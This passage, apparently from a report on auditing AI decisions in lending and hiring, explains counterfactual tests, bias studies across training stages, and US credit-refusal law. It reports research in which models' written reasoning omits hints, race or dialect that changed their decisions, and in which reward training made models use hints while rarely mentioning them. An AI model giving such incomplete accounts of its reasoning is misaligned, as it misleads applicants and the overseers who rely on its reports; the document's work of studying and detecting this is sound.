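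The bank also needs a control, because a model can give two different decisions on the same file. It should run all 1,000 files a second time without changing anything. If 40 decisions change, chance could account for about 40 of the original 60, leaving about 20 attributable to the name. If all six mentions were among those 20, the disclosure rate would be 30%.

Subtracting the changes that happen by chance can also hide a real effect. If every applicant has a 50% chance of approval under one name and a 60% chance under the other, two runs will disagree about half the time whether or not the name changes, so the subtraction gives about zero. The direction of the disagreements still reveals the effect, because in 1,000 pairs about 300 applicants would win approval only under the second name and about 200 only under the first.

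McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses this difference:

statistic = (b − c)²/(b + c)

b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. If 42 of the bank's 60 changes favoured one name and 18 the other, the statistic would be 24²/60 = 9.6. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about twice in 1,000 tests. The approval rates for the two names would differ by 24 in 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points. A split of 30 to 30 would give no evidence of a consistent preference, although the name might still help some applicants and hurt others.

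To explain why one applicant was refused, the bank has to run both versions of that applicant's file many times. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed two misleading labels in the code, the error appeared in 1 of 30, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

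Testing many facts creates another risk of false alarms. With 50 facts and the usual 5% threshold, two or three would look significant on average even if none mattered. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of facts, giving 0.1%, and the bank's 42-to-18 split would then narrowly fail. The bank could repeat the name test on new files to find out whether the effect is real.

### Hints that models use but leave out

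Researchers have run a version of this test on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint. When reinforcement learning led a model to use hints more often to gain reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

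Young repeated the design with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own earlier reply. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to size.

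Much of the difference between the two studies' results may come from their methods. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the newer study, nearly double its earlier rate, but Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge applied a broader standard. A second scoring method, which looked for key phrases first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6% overall on the same cases. The two scoring methods differed most on hints involving social pressure.

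| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | According to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer expected by the grading software | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning nearly always named the professor, but often without saying that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A bank would likewise overcount disclosure if it counted every mention of an applicant's name. It should count only reasons that give the name as grounds for the decision, and have people check a sample. Young also ran each version of a question only once, so some of the changes may have been due to chance, though settings that minimise randomness will have limited this.

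A model's reasoning is a better place than its final answer to look for what influenced its decision. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, classified 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint, and found that 11.8% acknowledged the hint in neither the reasoning nor the answer. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested the effect of planting text in the reasoning itself, such as an instruction to leave Einstein out of an answer, with an invented justification. The planted text influenced the outputs, but the models did not disclose it. Applicants and patients usually see only the answer, so a deployer should save the reasoning too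 if the developer makes it available.

How often a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer also depends on where the information came from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models clues about a user's views, such as those on politics or ethics. Identically worded clues appeared either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. When the answer followed the user's views, every model's reasoning was less likely to record a decision to tailor it if the clue came through the tool. The reasoning also left clues unrecorded more often when the model had to infer them from raw emails or notes than when it was given plain summaries. A bank's model that retrieves applicants' files through software works under similar conditions, so testing it with facts typed into the prompt could overstate how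 often it discloses what influenced its decisions.

Instructing the models to name their sources and explain how each had shaped the answer did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between the two routes in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models got worse at disclosing clues in the user's message.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. In one of its examples, a model first reasons that a coin could not travel along a sea of mercury because it would sink or get stuck. After a hint from a professor, it reasons that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along. The hint may have worked by changing the argument, which then led to the new answer. This is a fair criticism of treating every omission as a fabricated explanation.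 An omission can still mislead a loan applicant, however, if the applicant's name made the model argue that a debt was too large. The debt would be a real step in the model's reasoning, but correcting the debt figure would not remove the name's influence.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

The same omission also appears when models make realistic decisions about people, not just when they are given artificial hints. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whom to interview for a job, using real résumés and changing only the signals of race or gender. The prompts told the models not to discriminate. In simple prompts, these instructions nearly eliminated the gaps between groups. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the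 top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet with its reasoning turned on chose Black candidates and women for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed for 63 résumés, but its written reasoning did not mention race or gender as a factor for any of them. Some of the 63 could have changed by chance, but chance would not produce so large a gap in one direction.

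Removing names from résumés would not necessarily solve the problem. When the researchers replaced explicit signals with membership of an alumni network, from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one, gaps appeared again. This alone didn't prove that the models were responding to race, because the colleges also differ in prestige. The stronger evidence came from changing the models' internal activity.

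To do this, Karvonen and Marks ran matched examples through four models with public weights and averaged the internal numbers for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, that tracks race or gender. While the model reads a résumé, the correction adjusts its internal numbers, v:

v′ = v − (⟨v,u⟩ − b)·u

⟨v,u⟩ measures how far v lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 2 along the direction and the other averages 6, b is 4, and the correction moves every résumé to 4. Later calculations then can't use the difference along that direction.

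The correction cut the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 in all. It also worked on the alumni networks, although the directions came from a separate set of synthetic examples that signalled race explicitly. This supports the view that the models had inferred race from the college. The correction lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. A bank can apply the method only if it has the model's weights, and it would have to test the corrected model again on its own files.

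An auditor still has to guess which facts to change. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose them from a sample of files, then tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. They reported a fact as a hidden influence if changing it shifted decisions significantly and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. In the loan task, which used 2,500 synthetic applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others. It cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair, it described the same debt ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan and as an outweighed concern when it approved it.

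The search also found influences that a standard discrimination check might miss. For example, Gemma 3 27B approved applications written in a formal tone 4.4 points more often. Such an influence isn't necessarily improper, and whether the stated reasons disclose a gap between groups is a separate question from how to judge that gap. The edits also need checking, because a rewrite meant to change the tone could change the facts. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed facts for problems like this.

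Explanations that mention more factors are not necessarily more faithful. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned race, but in loan cases it sometimes added that race was irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, so a factor that affects the decision can stay off their list of hidden influences even when the model denies that it matters. A deployer should record denials separately, because a denial is false if the decision changes with that factor.

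### How much stated reasons still help

A test that looks only for omissions can make explanations seem worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models cases from seven datasets, including heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

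gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predicting models' accuracy from 80% to 84%, it closes 4 of the missing 20 points, which counts as a gain of 20%. Measured this way, gains ranged from 11% to 37%. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. When asked whether a car should swerve, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die and cited a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, even though that meant intervening.

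These results are compatible with the hiring study, because an explanation that correctly reports the importance of debt will improve predictions across most loan files even if it omits a smaller effect of the applicant's name. In the income task, explanations were no more likely to be badly misleading when sex or race was changed than when other details were, so the researchers found no general pattern of concealing protected traits. Stated reasons can therefore be a useful first guess about what mattered, but they are poor evidence that another factor had no effect.

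*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also help people predict a model's behaviour. The explanations made participants more confident as well, which is dangerous when an explanation is misleading.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has special knowledge of its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and found that each could learn to predict the other just as well. They also gave a predicting model three tools for reading another model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders, but none improved its predictions. A deployer can change the prompt and see how the model responds without settling this dispute.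 A complete automated investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2.

### Explaining a separate credit model

Many lenders score applicants with a conventional statistical model, and a language model could then explain the result. The explanation has to be faithful to the scoring model, because that model made the decision. If a high debt ratio lowered an applicant's score by 30 points and an employment gap lowered it by 5, a letter that gives the gap as the main reason is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

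Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate such contributions. SHAP divides a prediction among the applicant's features, while LIME fits a simple model to the scoring model's behaviour near one case. Both work best on tables of clearly defined features. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) point out in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* that these methods only approximate the original model and can be unstable or open to manipulation. The lender therefore needs to check that changing a feature moves the score roughly as the method predicts, and that the letter reports the largest contributions without adding other reasons.

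Cheng and colleagues take another approach. Their language model, LEXMA, makes the mortgage recommendation itself, writing its reasoning, then an explanation, then a decision to approve or deny. One stage of training rewards decisions that match those in a public set of mortgage records, and another rewards readable, polite letters to consumers without changing the decision rule. On a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, LEXMA scored about 0.90, against 0.73 to 0.77 for GPT-5. Loan professionals and consumers also preferred its explanations to those of the untuned model.

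An explanation written before the decision can influence it, but neither reward depends on whether it does. A model could learn to approve the right applicants for one reason and write down another. High ratings from readers can't rule this out, as Wen and colleagues' experiment showed. A counterfactual test would provide the missing evidence. If a letter gives the debt ratio as the reason for a denial, lowering the ratio should make approval more likely, and changing facts that the letter omits should have little effect.

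### The comparison with human explanation

People can't fully explain their decisions either. In *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), the law firm Debevoise questions whether a loan officer knows how much a general view of the economy contributed to a refusal. Lawyers who interview the same student may give different reasons for hiring them, and nobody can state the exact weight of the grades or the body language. Their firm can still name the main factors, what information it considered and who decided. Debevoise argues that most AI decisions can already meet this standard, and that requiring a complete account of a model's inner workings would hold AI to a higher standard than people.

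That is a good argument against requiring a complete account, but it doesn't show that a model's own statement of its main factors is good enough. Debevoise doesn't claim that it is, and warns that a model's answer about why it produced an output "almost certainly won't be accurate". Debevoise's example of an acceptable hiring tool assumes that the machine can identify the two factors that weighed most. The hint and hiring studies put that assumption in doubt, so the case for parity depends on getting those factors from a more reliable source, such as a counterfactual test.

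Scale is another difference. Lakkaraju observes in the AI2050 interview that one bad decision-maker can make only so many bad decisions, whereas an organisation may use an automated tool across a state or a country. The 2.4-point gap in the bank's example would amount to 2,400 decisions in every 100,000. An applicant whom one officer treats unfairly may get a fairer hearing from another, but if every branch uses the same model, the applicant is likely to meet the same bias each time. A defender of parity could answer that scale also makes correction easier, since fixing one model fixes every branch, while retraining hundreds of officers is slow and uncertain. But the bank has to find the bias first, and the written reasons may not reveal it.

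The same uniformity makes a model easier to examine than a person. Researchers have long tested employers with fictitious résumés that differ only in the name, which can expose a pattern across many employers. But no one can give a loan officer the same file 30 times under each of two names, because the officer would remember the earlier readings. A bank can run this test on a model in an afternoon. It makes sense to excuse a loan officer from proving which factors mattered, because the officer has no way to do so, but that reason doesn't apply to a bank that has saved the file, the prompt and the model version.

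## Testing for unequal treatment

A bank can't learn how it treats whole groups of real applicants just by showing that an applicant's name changes some decisions. An auditor can measure unequal treatment in several ways, and the same decisions can look fair by one measure and unfair by another.

### Three measures and what each one misses

The ratio of approval rates is one group's approval rate divided by another's. It requires only the decisions and each applicant's group, so it is often the easiest figure to get. But it does not account for any other differences between applicants, including those a lender may properly consider.

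The difference in error rates measures how much more often the bank is wrong about one group than another, for example by refusing people who would have repaid. This captures a harm that the ratio misses, but the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The third measure applies the counterfactual test to signals of group membership by checking whether the outcome changes between matched files that differ only in such a signal. This directly tests whether the signal changes decisions, but only for the signals the auditor thinks to change. For example, a model that rates applicants lower for their dialect but is unaffected by their names will pass a test on names. The test also doesn't account for past discrimination that may have shaped the rest of the file, such as the applicant's credit history.

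Suppose a bank's model approves 200 of 400 applicants from group A and 150 of 400 from group B. The approval rates are 50% and 37.5%, so the ratio is 0.75. Chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in 2,000 trials. Yet a model that ignores group membership could produce it by approving 75% of applicants with low debt and 25% of those with high debt:

| | Group A: approved | Group B: approved |
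|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 150 of 200 | 75 of 100 |
| High debt | 50 of 200 | 75 of 300 |
| All applicants | 200 of 400 | 150 of 400 |

Group B has a lower approval rate because more of its applicants have high debt, so changing the group signals in a file would not change the decision. If both groups had the same mix of debts and other relevant facts, and the approval totals were still 200 and 150, group membership would be a much more likely explanation for the gap. Giving group B's files the signals of group A might then lead to about 50 more approvals. The ratio is 0.75 in both cases, so the auditor needs the matched files to distinguish between them.

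Error rates can also differ between groups, even if no decision depends on group. Suppose 80% of low-debt applicants and 40% of high-debt applicants would repay, and the model can't tell who will repay among people with similar debts. The bank then refuses 100 of the 240 people in group A who would have repaid (42%) and 110 of the 200 in group B (55%). The bank sees outcomes only for the loans it made, of which 30% go bad in group A and 40% in group B. An auditor who saw only these default rates might conclude that the bank was too lenient with group B, even though it refuses a larger share of reliable borrowers in group B than in group A.

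The average difference across matched files can also mislead, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) therefore also average the sizes of the differences, ignoring direction. Random variation alone makes this second average positive, so the auditor again needs the control with unchanged files.

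### Running the same files through each stage of training

If a matched test reveals a gap, an auditor who has earlier versions of the model can look for the training stage where it appeared by running the same files through the base model, the instruction-tuned model (trained on written answers) and the preference-tuned model. A base model may continue the text instead of answering, so it helps to fix the possible answers and compare the probabilities each version gives to "approve" and "refuse".

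The table shows how to read some invented results, assuming the changes are too large to be due to chance.

| Gap in base model | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 points | 5 points | The base model's training text |
| 0 | 5 points | 5 points | The written answers |
| 0 | 0 | 5 points | The preference data and reward |
| 5 points | 5 points | 0 | Preference tuning, which removed the gap on these files |

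*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared the base and finished versions of ten models on hiring. Each prompt described a vacancy and two candidates, and the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year. On average, the disadvantage for candidates over 45, compared with those under 35, was 3.6 percentage points larger in the finished models than in the base models. It grew in eight of the ten models, and in IBM's Granite 4 it rose from zero to 10 points. The average changes in race and gender gaps depended heavily on a few unusual models.

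OLMo's intermediate versions suggest that fine-tuning on written answers, rather than the annotators, was the most likely source of the age gap. That stage also brought the largest improvement in choosing candidates who suited the job. Across all ten models, measures of suitability explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the finished models'. A base model may therefore show a small age gap simply because its choices depend little on what is in a candidate's file.

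*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models assigned higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to matching sentences that reversed the stereotype. In a small OLMo 2 model, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pre-training, and later stages barely changed the overall score. These results differ from the hiring study's but don't contradict them, because assigning probability to a sentence is a different task from choosing a candidate. An auditor should therefore use files from the decision in question, since a general test of stereotypes could point to the wrong training stage.

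Preference tuning can also introduce a bias. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a tilt towards harmless options through the training stages of two OLMo models, though this is not a demographic bias. In the Instruct model, the tilt increased sharply during direct preference optimization (DPO). The Think model also went through DPO but did not acquire the tilt. Its preference data compared strong and weak reasoning, whereas the Instruct model's data compared chat replies. Finding the stage where a bias appears therefore narrows the search, but the auditor still has to examine what the data rewarded and whether people or models made the choices.

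### When only the final model is available

Most banks and hospitals can test only the finished model. They can establish that a particular version, with a particular prompt, treats matched files differently, but not whether the annotators caused the difference. Finding a difference is enough reason to change the prompt, correct the model or stop using it.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 finished models on 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the candidate with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either had no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points. The researchers suggest that changes in alignment training reversed the bias. This is plausible,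 but the study included only one model from 2023 and no intermediate versions, so changes in the pre-training text could also have contributed.

A base model from another developer is a poor substitute for the missing one. Yahia and colleagues compared ten small models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Their overall bias scores differed by at most 4 points on one benchmark, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 points.

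A deployer that tests only its own model will also miss the effects of many organisations using similar ones. Bone and colleagues measured the share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models would usually reject, and who would therefore gain little by trying another employer. That share rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the finished ones, mostly because the finished models agreed more about who was qualified. With the finished models, it was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

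### The dialect study of 2024

Dialect, like a name, can signal group membership. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested its effect by adapting a method from linguistics in which listeners hear a message in two dialects and then judge the speaker. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and Standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in the first and "I am so happy" in the second. No prompt in these tests mentioned race.

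The models tended to match writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They associated the dialect most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. The association with the dialect explained only about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

The researchers also tested the models on hypothetical trials in which the defendant's text was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the African American English users and 22.8% of the Standard American English users. These figures combine texts matched for meaning with texts on different subjects, so subject matter may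 have contributed to the gaps, although the researchers report consistent results in both settings. Further tests with Appalachian English and with error-filled text suggested that a general bias against dialects or mistakes couldn't explain the prejudice.

Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They scored the adjectives that each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompts named the group, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When only the dialect indicated race, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. Feedback training reduced overt prejudice but not covert prejudice. They also state that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but their comparison showed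 no significant increase.

Human feedback was not the only difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Aligning to What?*, tuning Llama 3 8B on the HH-RLHF preference labels by three methods, including DPO. The overall pattern of covert associations persisted under all three methods, while overt associations changed more. Fine-tuning on written answers before DPO made the associations even harder to change.

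### Dialect tests on newer models

The models in the 2024 study are now old, but newer models show the same problem. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui, Holtermann and colleagues gave ten models passages in standard German and seven regional dialects. In scenarios such as sending two job seekers to different employers, GPT-5 Mini gave the dialect writer the option linked to less education in more than 95% of cases. Because the models had to divide two options between two writers, the result is better evidence of the direction of the bias than of how often a dialect speaker would lose a real job. The models were generally less biased against standard German with random errors than against dialect.

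A model's bias can also depend on whether it sees files together or one at a time. Kondapally and colleagues asked three models to rate the content of paired tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias against African American English was usually larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it saw them separately. In DeepSeek-V3, the standardised differences grew by 52% on average. A bank that ranks applicants against one another should therefore test the model's rankings, because testing it on one file at a time could make it look fairer than it is in use.

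These two studies also challenge the idea that models show less bias when a group is named. Bui and colleagues found that describing someone as a dialect writer usually produced more bias than giving the model a sample of the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect increased bias in two of their three models in the side-by-side test. These results only partly contradict those of Hofmann and colleagues, who named a race rather than a dialect. Safety training might cover racial labels but not labels for ways of speaking.

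The result of a test can reverse depending on which outcome it measures. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), two small models refused requests more often when users said they were Black. Refusals fell almost to zero when users wrote the instruction in African American English, but the answers on sensitive subjects were more negative. The researchers drafted the dialect prompts with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results.

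Evidence on Claude Haiku 4.5 is much thinner. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, had the model choose janitor or software engineer as the job for the writers of 15 paired sentences. It chose janitor 14 times for African American English and 8 times for Standard American English. Some pairs differed in more than dialect. In one pair, one writer was "exhausted" and the other "tired as hell", so the model may have reacted to the swearing.

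### Alignment and the recognition of race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, propose an explanation for the split between overt and covert bias. They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B. When asked directly about racial stereotypes, the base model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the aligned model 8.1%. But when asked to pair the words "black" and "white" with other words, the base model linked "black" to guilt, weapons or negative words 64.1% of the time and the aligned model 91.4%. An unbiased model would do so about 50% of the time.

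Sun and colleagues then examined how smaller versions of the model represented the two words internally. In ambiguous prompts, the aligned version represented them more as colours than as races, while the base version represented both meanings. The researchers suggest that a model that doesn't represent race won't apply what it learned about avoiding racial bias. When they replaced the aligned version's internal activity for the two words with activity from a prompt about race, biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

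This is good evidence that alignment changed how the model interpreted the words, but weaker evidence about decisions. If the model interpreted "black" as a colour, some of the pairings may reflect the old association of darkness with evil. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model scored 38.5%, which indicates a bias in the opposite direction. Loan files are more likely to contain names than the word "black". An auditor should test the signals that appear in the files, including indirect ones that the model might not identify as racial.

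### Remedies for biased feedback

Researchers disagree about whether to change the annotators, the way developers combine their judgements, the rules or the finished model.

The case for more representative annotators is strongest where groups judge differently. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that demographic groups applied some distinct rules, such as whether a model should refuse or gently redirect someone who repeats misinformation. Those rules predicted where the groups' judgements diverged, though the paper does not claim that identity caused the difference. Earlier research is mixed, and *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that some studies found no relevant link between annotators' backgrounds and their judgements. Another reason to include affected groups, discussed by Coyne, is that their members may foresee harms that outsiders miss.

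Changing the annotators will achieve little if the answers they compare are too similar to disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, found that preference training couldn't effectively steer a model towards particular values when the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, but worked better when the answers were deliberately varied. Similarly, *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4 points less often on African American Language than on White Mainstream English, and annotators can't correct this unless they see text in the dialect. Even that may not be enough, because Barnhart and colleagues tuned a model on preference data that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English, and the covert biases largely persisted.

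A developer could instead model each group's judgements separately. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes one method, jury learning, which predicts individual ratings from the text, the annotator and the annotator's groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) tunes a separate language model for each group, using the same number of ratings from each. This keeps minority judgements visible, but someone still has to decide how much each group counts. Suppose one group makes up a fifth of annotators, and 80% of its members find an answer demeaning, compared with 30% of the other annotators. The overall share who find it demeaning is 40% if every person counts equally and 55% if the two groups count equally, so a majority rule would accept the answer in the first case and reject it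 in the second.

Written rules make such choices easier to inspect. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a model trained on principles from the public showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's principles, and did as well on language and mathematics tests. This result supports consulting the public about rules, but the study didn't compare training on rules with training on annotators' judgments, or test rules written by experts. Specialists in discrimination could write a rule that most people would overlook, such as judging the same content equally in any dialect. The model would still have to apply the rule, and in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, instructions not to discriminate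 failed once the prompts became realistic.

The best direct evidence that bias can be corrected after training comes from hiring, where Karvonen and Marks sharply reduced race and gender gaps by removing information about both from the models' internal activity. Sun and colleagues reduced bias by adding information about race, but this doesn't contradict the hiring result because they used a word-association task. Retraining has been less reliable. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both dialect versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. The bias shrank for half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately, but when it rated them side by side, the bias shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Ullasci and colleagues had one model criticise an answer and another revise it, which reduced bias in all three models they tried, but they relied on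 15 sentence pairs and a language model's scores.

### Why fair representation doesn't guarantee fair decisions

A model trained on feedback from a perfectly representative panel of annotators can still treat applicants unfairly. An annotator who reads one loan refusal can judge whether it sounds reasonable, but can't see that the model approved a matching applicant from another group. Someone has to compare the two files to detect the unequal treatment.

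The annotators may also share a prejudice. Suppose the panel mirrors the population, and 60% of every group prefers recommendations that favour applicants with polished prose. With the settings from the hospital example, tuning could produce a model that favours those applicants 98% of the time. Applicants who write in a dialect would then lose nearly every close comparison, even though dialect speakers were proportionally represented on the panel.

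The people affected by a decision may also differ from the general public. A group that makes up 5% of the population would get one seat in 20 on a representative panel, even if it made up half of a court's defendants. Giving the group more seats might be justified, but it could still be outvoted.

Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. A developer could create such examples by showing annotators two matched files with the model's decision on each, and asking whether anything relevant justifies a difference between the decisions. Annotators would then judge how the model treats different people, which they can't do when they compare two answers about the same applicant.

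## Explaining a credit refusal

When a bank refuses someone credit, the applicant gets a letter about that one application and never sees the matched files that could reveal unequal treatment. Both US and EU law regulate what the bank has to explain.

Suppose a language model advises a bank to refuse a personal loan, and a loan officer accepts the advice. The applicant's monthly debt payments take up 46% of income, and the file shows an eight-month gap in employment. Because the bank saved the prompt and the model version, it can run the file through the model 100 times as submitted, then change several facts one at a time and run each altered file 100 times. The results below are invented.

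| Version of the file | Approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 12 |
| Debt payments at 36% of income | 71 |
| No employment gap | 38 |
| Five more years at the same address | 13 |
| Longer credit history | 11 |

Lowering the debt payments has by far the largest effect, and removing the gap has a smaller one. The last two changes have no effect beyond chance.

### The US duty to give reasons

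The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the Act, the lender has 30 days from a completed application to send its decision, with either the reasons or a notice that the applicant can ask for them. The reasons must be "specific", indicate the "principal reason(s)" and "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023).

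The official commentary on the regulation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender can't leave out a principal reason just because it would look odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for a low score, the lender has to include it in the letter. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short.

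The commentary describes a way to choose the reasons when a lender uses a conventional scoring system, which has points for each factor. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 30 points for debt, 25 for employment and 20 for time at their address, and this applicant scored 12, 20 and 19. The shortfalls are 18, 5 and 1, so debt comes first and employment second. A language model doesn't produce points for each factor, so the bank can't make this comparison. The closest substitute is a counterfactual test like the one in the table. Regulation B doesn't prescribe a single method, but its drafters had scoring systems in mind, and a bank can't be certain that a regulator would accept a counterfactual test.

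### Two failing reasons and a passing one

Under Regulation B, a bank cannot explain a credit refusal just by saying that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or scored too low. A bank that writes only "Your application did not meet the standard of our automated assessment" therefore has not given a sufficient reason, and the applicant cannot tell what to correct or dispute.

Giving "insufficient credit history" as the reason is a more dangerous failure. A longer credit history made no difference to the model's advice, but the reason is specific, lenders often use it, and a language model could easily produce it when asked. An applicant who believed the letter might spend two years building a credit record and then be refused again.

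An adequate reason for the same refusal would match the test results: "We refused your application mainly because your monthly debt payments are 46% of your income. The eight-month gap in your employment also counted against you." The regulation doesn't require the figures, but they are worth including because an applicant who has already paid off one of the debts will notice that the percentage is wrong.

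When a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons given must, under the commentary, relate to the factors the officer actually reviewed. An officer who studied the file and independently found the debts too high can honestly give that reason. If the officer simply accepted the model's advice, there are no separate reasons to give, so the bank has to find out which factors led to that advice.

A refusal can also be due to chance. If the model approved the submitted file in 50 of 100 runs, only the random draw would explain this refusal, and Regulation B has no standard reason for that. The bank would do better to prevent this by sending close cases to an officer who decides them from scratch.

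### The withdrawn circulars and the end of the effects test

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they had to give reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a second circular in 2023, it warned them not to pick the closest reason on the sample form if it wasn't the real one. Two lawyers, Mogilnicki and Stein, objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* (2023) that the second circular departed from existing law and created uncertainty.

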